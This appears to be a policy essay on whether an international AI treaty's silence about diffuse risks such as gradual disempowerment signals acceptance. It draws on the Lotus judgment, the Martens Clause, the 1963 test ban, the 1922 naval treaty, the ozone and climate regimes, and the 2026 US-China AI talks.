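People who care most about diffuse risks would no longer face vetoes, because countries that wanted common rules on backups and fault warnings could adopt them without waiting for the United States or Russia. Kahler suggests that some global negotiations may go better without the United States, given its recent conduct in them. But without it, the members would have less power over American suppliers and might have to use access to their own markets as leverage. Small countries would also need to staff two sets of meetings,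 which would worsen the shortage of diplomats that makes a narrow treaty attractive.

Military and industrial automation would be the hardest issue to assign to a forum. Competition discourages restraint there more than anywhere else, so a forum without the great powers could do little about it. If the great powers limited their own forum to identifiable catastrophes, it would have no mandate to discuss such automation.

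## Whether leaving a risk out signals that it is accepted

If the great powers negotiated only over identifiable catastrophes, their treaty would not mention the automation of government ministries or the gradual loss of human influence. Advocates of a wider treaty worry that leaving these risks out would signal acceptance. This could mean that states may legally do whatever the treaty does not forbid, that people will take the omission as approval, or that companies and governments will shift their efforts to whatever the treaty leaves out. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a court could rule that the omission has no legal effect while companies still treat it as permission.

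### The Lotus judgment

The legal claim usually rests on the *Lotus* case, which arose from a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, Lieutenant Demons, for manslaughter. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave its courts jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it needed no such rule as long as it did not violate international law. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The majority reasoned that the law binding states comes from their consent, so restrictions on their independence cannot be presumed.

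By this reasoning, a treaty that banned AI-assisted biological weapons and ignored automated ministries would leave states as free to automate their ministries as they were before. The Lotus principle also concerns international law as a whole, so conduct that one treaty leaves out may still violate another. A state whose automated courts denied people a fair trial would violate any human rights treaty that guaranteed one, even if the AI treaty did not mention courts.

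The judges also drew no conclusion from a rejected proposal. France pointed out that negotiators of the relevant convention had rejected a Turkish amendment to extend Turkey's jurisdiction. The majority thought the text was clear without this history, and noted that the drafters had also dropped a version limiting Turkey to crimes committed in its own territory. If a government proposed a clause on human influence and it was rejected, the rejection would therefore not prove that the treaty allowed the opposite.

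Lawyers still disagree about what the principle means. In 2010 the ICJ advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence was lawful because no rule prohibited it. *Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) agrees with most of the opinion but calls this approach "an old, tired view of international law". It argues that conduct nobody has prohibited may be merely tolerated, permissible or even desirable, and that the law can be deliberately silent. *Declaration of Judge Tomka, Vice President* (2010) objects to treating the UN Security Council's silence about Kosovo's declaration as tacit approval.

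Quane (2014), in *Silence in International Law*, distinguishes two readings of the Lotus principle. On the first, international law gives states legal permission to do whatever it does not prohibit. On the second, states are free only in fact, because the law does not address the matter, as with sharpening pencils. Only the first reading brings silence close to acceptance. Quane also doubts that a principle based on state sovereignty can be extended beyond states, and companies make many of the decisions behind diffuse risks. National law determines whether a bank may dismiss its loan officers, for example, and a treaty's silence does not change that law.

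### How treaties deny that silence is permission

Negotiators who worry about how a gap will be read can explain it in the treaty. A preamble can record that the parties regard a problem as unsolved. It creates no duty by itself, but courts use it to interpret the rest of the treaty. A saving clause goes further and protects other rules from the new treaty. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 states that nothing in it weakens the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which had already banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

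The best-known clause of this kind, the Martens Clause, dates from a peace conference in The Hague in 1899. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) recounts that delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The large military powers wanted the right to execute them, while smaller states wanted them treated as lawful combatants. The Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed a declaration that in cases the rules did not cover, people would remain protected by international law, as derived from custom, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". The Belgian delegate, who had opposed some of the draft provisions, could then vote for them.

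Later treaties on war repeated the Martens clause, but lawyers have never settled what it does. Ticehurst describes three readings, the narrowest being that custom still applies after states sign a treaty. A wider reading is that conduct is not lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. Under the widest, humanity and public conscience are standards in their own right. Paulina Rob, in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series*, describes one version of the clause as a "reverse Lotus principle", but notes that this version does not settle how to fill the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law because its content was not developed in enough detail.

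Governments have preferred a narrow reading of the Martens Clause when a broader one could restrict them. When the ICJ considered nuclear weapons in 1996, the United Kingdom accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not by itself make them lawful. It then argued that they were lawful unless someone could identify a customary rule against them, which left the clause with little legal effect. A similar clause in an AI treaty would rebut the argument that anything the treaty omits is permitted, but it would not stop a government from automating its courts.

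### What people infer from an omission

Laws can change behaviour even when nobody enforces them. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), Cass Sunstein argued that a law expresses a judgment about what is valuable or acceptable, and can shift social norms by doing so. Richard McAdams described how this might happen in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). If a city bans smoking in restaurants, smokers may learn that more of their neighbours dislike smoke than they had thought, and stop smoking there because they expect disapproval, even when no inspector is present.

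An omission could work the same way only if it told people something they did not already believe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that governments accept the gradual loss of human influence. Governments that accept it will certainly leave it out of their treaty. Governments that worry about it might still leave it out 80% of the time, because it is so hard to negotiate over. After seeing the omission, the observer should put the chance of acceptance at

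$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 35\%$$

which is hardly more than before. If worried governments would leave the subject out only 10% of the time, the same omission would raise the figure to 81%.

Omitting a risk from a treaty is most revealing when people expected the treaty to cover it. A prominent campaign for inclusion can therefore backfire, because it raises expectations and makes a failure look more like a decision. When negotiators removed the right to human review from the Council of Europe's convention, anyone comparing the drafts could see that governments had considered it and declined. A treaty's title and stated purpose also affect how people interpret an omission. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* calls for an agreement to prevent "universally unacceptable risks", and readers might well conclude that governments found any risk left off such a list acceptable. They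 would be less likely to draw that conclusion from a treaty on AI and biological weapons.

Experiments support parts of the theory. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) found that after the US Supreme Court ruled for same-sex couples in 2015, Americans came to believe that more of their compatriots supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions did not change. Geoffrey Wallace (2013) found that information about international law could reduce Americans' support for torture, and that how precise the rules were and who enforced them mattered more than how binding they were. Both studies concern conduct that a ruling or treaty addressed. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who read a treaty banning certain AI risks judge a risk it omits differently from people who read no treaty.

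The closest evidence comes from research on warning labels for false news. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would have shared about 30% of the false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines, people would have shared 16% of the labelled ones but 36% of the unlabelled ones, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked the unlabelled headlines. This effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, which removed the reason to assume that an unlabelled headline had been checked.

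This is decent evidence that a partial warning can make whatever it leaves out look safer. The effect may be weaker for a treaty, because people can easily imagine a fact-checker going through every headline, but few would assume that diplomats had examined every AI risk.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

The practical claim is easier to check, because governments have twice limited one part of an arms race and left a related part unrestricted. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but still allowed them underground. The yearly counts below come from Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, which includes a few underwater tests with the atmospheric ones.

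| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The claim that testing moved to where the treaty allowed it fits the Soviet programme better than the American one. The Soviet Union carried out almost no underground tests before the treaty and 18 in 1966. The United States had moved underground before the treaty, with 57 such tests in 1962 and fewer in each of the next five years. The two superpowers' combined totals, 134 underground tests before 1964 and 1,177 from then on, seem to confirm the claim, but they don't show when each country made the move.

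Even so, underground tests did not fully replace the others. The two countries together carried out about 80 tests a year in 1957 and 1958, and about 61 a year on average from 1964 to 1970. 1962 would be a misleading baseline because both countries were catching up that year after a pause in testing, which lasted from November 1958 to September 1961 according to Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*.

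Without the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States would almost certainly have kept testing underground, and probably in the atmosphere too. The treaty strengthened the underground programme politically, because President Kennedy sought the support of the military and the Senate by promising to continue it vigorously. The Soviet Union had less experience of underground testing and would probably have moved its tests underground more slowly without the ban.

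Moving tests underground also reduced the harm. Many underground tests released radioactive material into the air, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, but they spread far less fallout than explosions in the open. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, carried out most of the atmospheric tests after 1963, with 69 between them.

The treaty may have had a larger effect on public attention. In a 1984 article, the historian Paul Boyer described how American activism against nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963, partly because the treaty made the danger seem smaller. He also blamed other things, including the Vietnam War, which gave activists a more urgent cause. Many people stopped thinking about underground tests, though they may not have approved of them.

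### Cruisers after 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons each and guns of 8-inch calibre, but it did not limit their number.

Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard. By 1939 the five countries had built around 60 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for cruisers, and the three largest navies did not accept limits until 1930, when the United States was allowed 18 of these ships, Britain 15 and Japan 12.

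Some of these ships would have existed anyway. Britain already had large cruisers with 7.5-inch guns, which was one reason the treaty set the limit as high as 10,000 tons, and the American and Japanese navies were working on ships to counter them before the conference. The battleship race might also have slowed without a treaty. According to Leicht, the agreement came about because Britain could no longer afford the race and America did not need more naval power. The treaty probably made cruisers larger and more alike, and gave admirals who could not have battleships a reason to ask for cruisers.

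Cruisers clearly did not replace everything the navies gave up. At the opening of the Washington naval conference in 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three largest navies give up 66 large warships, finished or under construction, totalling about 1.88 million tons. The 1930 limits on cruisers with large guns came to about 435,000 tons for the same three navies, or 23% of that. This comparison is rough, because many of the 66 ships were old and would soon have been scrapped anyway. But cruiser building was also slow to get approval in the United States, where Congress approved eight large cruisers in 1924 and then waited until 1929 to approve fifteen more.

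In both cases, the permitted activity served much the same purpose as the banned one. An underground explosion can show whether a warhead works, and a cruiser can protect or attack shipping. A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons should cause little movement into permitted activities, because a model's refusal to help with such a weapon gives nobody a new reason to automate a benefits office. Limits on the size of training runs are more likely to cause such movement. A company that could not train a larger model might instead spend the money selling its existing models to more banks and ministries, which would increase dependence on those models.

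### When a weak clause is worse than silence

Sceptics of inclusion can argue that a weak provision signals acceptance more than silence does. If a treaty contains a promise to "promote appropriate human oversight", a minister can point to it as action taken, and a company can claim that its software meets the international standard because an official clicks "approve". Campaigners can still say that governments have done nothing about human influence if the treaty doesn't mention it. The cruiser limits are a warning, because they were lenient and navies used them as a design target.

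Research on human rights treaties partly supports the sceptics. In a 2005 article on "empty promises", Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that governments often joined such treaties without treating their people better, and sometimes treated them worse. They suggested that governments could use membership as cover for abuse. But they found that practice improved where citizens had strong links to international civil society groups, which could use the treaties to press governments to change.

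A weak clause is most dangerous when it sounds like a solution and nobody is in a position to complain. If negotiators openly describe the problem as unsolved in the clause, ministers can claim much less credit for it. Shallow agreements can do harm in other ways, but this harm depends largely on how the clause is worded.

### A single sentence reserving the subject

Negotiators could try to avoid both problems with one sentence: "The absence of rules in this agreement on the loss of human influence over economic and political decisions does not imply that the parties accept it, and nothing in this agreement prevents a party from regulating it." The first half would answer the legal claim, which is weak anyway. The second half would be more useful because it could help a small state defend stricter rules against a foreign supplier, much as the tobacco convention helped Uruguay.

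The sentence in the preamble would have less effect on public opinion. The headline experiment suggests that people stop misreading an omission when they know what it means. But its participants saw the labels next to the headlines, and hardly anyone reads a treaty's preamble, so officials would have to repeat the sentence's message whenever they announced or defended the agreement.

Stating in a treaty that an omitted risk is not accepted would do little to ensure that the risk is addressed later, as the 1963 nuclear test ban shows. Its text expressly left room for a later ban on underground explosions, and its preamble committed the parties to keep seeking an end to all tests. States did not conclude a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association.

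The history of chemical weapons is a little more encouraging. When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and some non-aligned countries objected that leaving out chemical weapons might intensify the chemical arms race. In an article of the 1972 convention, the parties therefore recognised the goal of banning chemical weapons and promised to continue negotiating. The chemical convention opened for signature 21 years later. In the meantime, Iraq used chemical weapons extensively against Iran, even though the 1925 protocol, which the 1972 convention had left in force, already prohibited their use. It is hard to know whether the promise brought the chemical convention any closer, but because of it, governments could not argue that they had chosen to leave chemical weapons alone.

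Negotiators could easily agree to a sentence saying only that leaving a risk out does not mean accepting it, since no government would have to change what it does. A promise to negotiate would be harder to agree on. At the 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and a government that expects to gain from automation might do the same. If insisting on the promise threatened the ban on biological weapons, the promise's supporters could settle for the first sentence and a date for reviewing the omission. Ministries and companies could still become dependent on AI before that date.

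## Whether agreement is easier to reach early

A review date is useful only if governments can still change course when it comes. People who want a treaty to cover diffuse risks from the start argue that changing course becomes harder each year, as more organisations rely on AI. Sceptics reply that governments know too little to write good rules now and would write better ones later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

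Both sides can appeal to the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they find out, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. A government that had foreseen traffic jams and exhaust fumes could have planned its towns differently at little cost. By the time these problems were obvious, millions of people lived where they could not manage without a car.

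The dilemma supports waiting for knowledge as much as it supports acting before dependence sets in. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could notice quickly and correct easily, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. For AI, that favours duties like the practice run, because an office that can still work without its software can go back to human decisions. Governments could agree on such a duty without predicting how AI will affect human influence, which they would have to do to set a limit on AI's share of GDP.

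Governments can sometimes correct a problem late, though slowly. They did end sales of leaded petrol for cars, but Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped only in 2021, almost a century after the fuel first went on sale.

### How waiting could make agreement harder

Suppose a ministry replaces 2,000 caseworkers with software and saves €80 million a year. In the first year it could reverse the decision by rehiring many of the same people. Ten years later it would have to train 2,000 new caseworkers, with few experienced staff left to teach them, and the €80 million a year would be funding other programmes. The software supplier and the finance ministry would oppose the reversal. The caseworkers' union, which might once have campaigned for a treaty on human review, might no longer exist.

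Gradual disempowerment may reduce people's ability to respond to it, whereas ozone loss did not make diplomats worse at negotiating. Kulveit and colleagues expect voters, courts and officials to lose influence as AI replaces human work, and the same groups would have to demand and enforce a remedy. Evidence of this loss could therefore improve while governments became less able to reverse it.

This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it assumes much of what is in dispute. Anyone who doubts that people are losing influence will also doubt that their institutions are becoming too weak to respond. Even on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people's share of influence could shrink for a long time before they lost the means to protect themselves, giving institutions some years to act. The argument for urgency works only if people would not notice the problem until those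 years had passed.

A serious correlated failure often makes supervisors stronger, as the 2008 financial crisis did. But while governments wait, hospitals and banks can still become more dependent on a few suppliers.

### Leicht's case against early treaties

Leicht doubts that governments will agree on much before advanced AI has had serious effects. One reason is the lack of American interest. Leicht also thinks countries that joined a process led by China would risk losing access to American chips and models. Smaller AI powers have little to bargain with and know less about AI than the governments they want to restrain. Checking the most advanced models would also mean showing outsiders secrets that the United States and China increasingly guard.

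These obstacles are serious for any agreement on how states build advanced AI. They matter less for a duty to warn foreign customers about a faulty model, or a duty to practise working without that model, because neither duty requires a country to reveal how it trains its systems.

Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's evidence is their response to an American plan to sort countries into three tiers by how freely they could import advanced AI chips. The plan put India in the second tier and split EU members across tiers. Leicht argues that governments that understood what the chips were worth would have threatened and bargained to get into a better tier, but hardly any did. Awareness has clearly grown since then, judging by the number of leaders who raised AI at the UN in September 2026. But those leaders may still disagree about which AI risks to act on.

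Their views can also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Leicht expects AI to keep surprising governments and governments to reopen earlier compromises each time, as they did with the EU's AI Act. Negotiators could schedule regular revisions to handle matters of detail, but a government that had just decided AI was vital to its security would probably want to leave the treaty rather than adjust its reporting duties.

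Leicht therefore expects useful agreements to be narrow responses to events. These could include a pathogen or cyberattack that threatens several states at once, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or an arms race that becomes too expensive for the countries leading it. Only one of Leicht's examples, mass migration caused by economic disruption, would come from a diffuse risk. Leicht accepts that states will never reach agreements on many subjects, and warns that leaders in a crisis can ignore their experts, as they did when drafting the Treaty of Versailles.

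Leicht recommends preparing narrow proposals in advance, in separate pieces that leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting. Leicht also concedes that governments that wait for complete clarity may act far too late. Leicht and advocates of early action both want people to draft rules now, but they disagree about whether governments will adopt any of them before a crisis.

### Whether a slow harm produces an event

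Slow harms sometimes lead to a sudden disaster. Londoners had lived with coal smoke for centuries when a five-day smog in December 1952 killed at least 4,000 people, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act less than four years later.

An accident can also lead to rules on a related slow harm. After a series of tanker accidents off the American coast in the winter of 1976–77, the United States pressed for a new conference. That conference, held in 1978, extended the requirements for separate ballast tanks and oil-washing systems, which cut tankers' routine discharges. Negotiators were already familiar with the idea of separate tanks, which supports Leicht's advice to have proposals ready.

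Gradual disempowerment would probably produce scandals, but they might not lead to a treaty. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of software that scored applicants by risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the country later set up a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. These were national responses to what looked like a failure of Dutch administration. If software made better decisions than officials, there might be no scandal, and people could lose influence comfortably, as Duvenaud describes.

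A measurement can sometimes prompt governments to act as a disaster would. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. There had been no sudden disaster, but the "ozone hole" gave people something to picture. A comparable finding about human influence might be that officials in twenty countries caught only 12 of every 200 faulty AI recommendations in a test. Governments would have to start such tests before they had an alarming result to motivate them, which is a reason to agree early on a duty to measure and report, even if stricter duties have to wait.

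Correlated failures produce shocks much more readily, but even the CrowdStrike failure did not lead to a treaty. Negotiators can easily miss the opportunity a shock gives them.

### Why the ozone treaty led to cuts sooner than the climate treaty

Governments can adopt a framework convention first and agree on binding limits later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required states to cooperate on research and take measures against activities likely to damage the ozone layer, but set no specific limits (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, 2013). Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in many refrigerators and spray cans.

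The 1992 climate convention also began with general aims. Its 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets only for industrialised countries, which were to cut emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels on average. The United States never ratified it. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each state chooses its own target, and the United States has left the agreement twice. Hafezi and Wood (2026), in *Reframing climate diplomacy*, blame the poor results on voluntary pledges, weak enforcement and short political horizons. They note that the largest short-term falls in emissions came from the 2009 financial crisis and the COVID-19 lockdowns rather than from treaties.

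Agreement on ozone also came slowly. Americans reacted quickly to the first warnings about CFCs, and sales of aerosol cans fell by 25% in 1975 after growing by about 25% a year for two decades. But American, Canadian and Nordic efforts to get international limits failed for the next ten years, according to de Búrca and colleagues. Research in the early 1980s was inconclusive. European producers suspected, wrongly, that their American competitors had substitutes ready and wanted a ban for commercial advantage. In the United States, the chemical company DuPont helped organise producers and users against further controls.

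In the mid-1980s, a review by nearly all the leading scientists in the field found that even 3% annual growth in CFC output would probably cause dangerous ozone loss. A senior DuPont manager revealed that the company had stopped work on promising substitutes in 1981 because there was no profitable market for them. A legal limit would create that market, and the industry alliance soon endorsed a limit on the growth of emissions. The United States could also credibly threaten unilateral trade restrictions, which persuaded hesitant countries to negotiate.

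The ozone case counts against the claim that agreement is always easier early. Companies' opposition to regulation grew after the first warnings, then eased when substitutes became a business opportunity. Better knowledge also helped a great deal. It has helped less with climate change, where three decades of stronger evidence have not produced comparable cuts in emissions.

The main difference was what states had to give up. A modest number of companies made CFCs, for a limited range of products, while fossil fuels powered almost every economy. Hafezi and Wood report that annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from 6.5 to 25.1 billion tonnes between 1950 and 2000. In a 2007 comparison of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, Cass Sunstein wrote that the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, because the cuts were cheap and would prevent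 many cases of skin cancer. This made the CFC decision close to the independent case described earlier. Climate policy is closer to the competitive case, since each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets only part of the benefit.

The design of the Montreal Protocol also helped. It restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside the agreement and let the poorest users delay their cuts. It required members to reassess the limits at least every four years in light of new evidence, and a fund later paid developing countries' extra costs. Committees drawn largely from industries that used the chemicals searched for alternatives. According to De Búrca and colleagues, one committee found that AT&T, an American telephone company, and a small partner had developed a harmless solvent for cleaning circuit boards. The climate convention could not easily copy the trade restrictions,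 because almost everything countries trade takes energy to make.

De Búrca and colleagues conclude that arrangements of this kind tend to arise where governments cannot write complete rules in advance but do not fundamentally disagree, and where the issue is not a matter of high politics. Warnings about faulty hospital models fit this description fairly well. A few companies supply most of the models, and a framework convention on such warnings could plausibly lead to specific duties within a few years. Gradual disempowerment looks much more like climate change. AI could spread through the whole economy as fossil fuels did, human work, the main substitute, costs more, and some states see AI as a source of military power.

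### When waiting is the better choice

A simple calculation shows what the case for early action depends on. Suppose governments that negotiate now have a 15% chance of reaching an agreement. Because they know so little, it would be worth only 60% of a well-informed one. The expected value of acting now is

$$0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.09$$

where 1 is the value of a well-informed agreement. If governments wait, they have a 40% chance of the full agreement, unless they have already lost control of the problem. If the probability of that loss is $p$, the expected value of waiting is

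$$0.40 \times (1 - p)$$

The two are equal when $p = 1 - 0.09/0.40 = 0.775$, so waiting is better unless loss of control is more than 77.5% likely. Over a ten-year wait, that would mean a risk of about 14% a year, more than most people who worry about gradual disempowerment would claim.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Waiting is better unless the loss of control is more likely than |
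|---|---|
| As above | 77.5% |
| Chance of agreement now is 5% | 92.5% |
| Early agreement is worth 30% of a well-informed one | 88.8% |
| Chance of agreement now is 30% | 55% |
| Chance of agreement later is 20% | 55% |
| Chance is 30% now and 20% later | 10% |

Leicht's view fits the second row, and someone who thinks dependence will harden interests quickly might expect the last row. Neither has the data to establish these numbers.

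The calculation so far also gives governments only one attempt, which favours waiting. In practice, they could negotiate now and try again if they failed. If the chance of success on the second attempt is $q$, the expected value of starting now becomes

$$0.09 + 0.85 \times q \times (1 - p)$$

If a failed first attempt leaves the later chance at 40%, starting now is better whatever the risk of losing control. With no such risk, starting now is worth 0.43, compared with 0.40 for waiting. If early talks build trust and expertise that raise the later chance to 50%, starting now is worth 0.515. But if failure leaves governments tired of the subject and lowers the later chance to 30%, starting now is worth only 0.345. The two options are equal when the later chance after a failure is about 36%, so a fairly small effect of early talks on later ones can determine which option is better.

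The historical evidence on that effect is mixed. Efforts on ozone failed for ten years before governments reached an agreement, and the contacts and research from those years probably helped. More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has not yet led to formal negotiations. An early agreement would also be worth more than the 60% assumed here if governments could improve it later, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. It could be worse than no agreement if it persuaded ministers that they had solved the problem.

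The assumptions also differ between duties. Governments already know enough to write a rule about fault warnings, so an early version might be worth 95% as much as a later one. If the chance of agreement were 40% both now and later, waiting would be better only if the risk of losing control were below 5%. This calculation overstates the case for waiting because it ignores the patients whom the warnings could protect in the meantime. For a general limit on how many decisions states hand to AI, the first row of the table seems more accurate, since nobody knows where to set the limit.

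### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN now has two bodies that could develop shared knowledge before a crisis. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Each year the panel summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, can discuss AI's social and economic effects, human rights and human oversight as well as safety. These topics are broad enough to include gradual disempowerment and correlated failure, though neither is listed. Both bodies cover only civilian uses of AI, which excludes military automation.

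Neither body can impose duties on states. The Dialogue's chairs summarise the discussion, and governments are to look for common understandings only after the second meeting, in New York in 2027. The great powers are not obviously converging in the meantime. A 2026 briefing from Brookings, a Washington think tank, was titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

In a broader assessment in November, AI100, a long-running Stanford University project on the effects of AI, found that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Its experts described summits, treaties and declarations as fragmentary, criticised the declarations for having no legal force, and said attention had shifted from safety to economic benefits. They thought effective rules would require cooperation between the United States and China,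 which both treat AI as a contest they must win.

The scientific panel may still be useful. The review that helped settle the ozone dispute was persuasive because nearly every leading scientist took part, and the UN panel could do something similar for AI. But ozone researchers had satellite data, whereas hardly anyone collects data on whether human review changes automated decisions. Asking governments for that data would help the panel address gradual disempowerment more than another summary of existing research would.

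### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year, and disputes over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described their approaches as contrasting.

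Trump told the other leaders at APEC that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. But he also urged the region's economies to use AI to upgrade their industries. Neither leader presented the spread of AI through companies and ministries as a danger in itself, and both have economic reasons to encourage it.

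The meeting's most specific result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. If both countries kept the pledge, it would limit automation where competitive pressure is strongest, but only for major operations. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends might also satisfy it.

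The two governments had already agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up their channel for reporting incidents. China's account of that meeting presented cooperation as a way to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said officials also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models and for keeping human judgement in control (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

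These arrangements are narrow and bilateral, as Leicht predicted, but the two countries reached them without being forced to by a disaster. They are modest evidence that rivals can agree on something useful in advance when they have to give up little.

The incident channel could be the easiest place to include a diffuse risk. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Officials could decide, without a new treaty, that a dangerous fault in a model used by hospitals or banks in both countries was serious enough. Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to include, because no single event would give either government a reason to use the channel.
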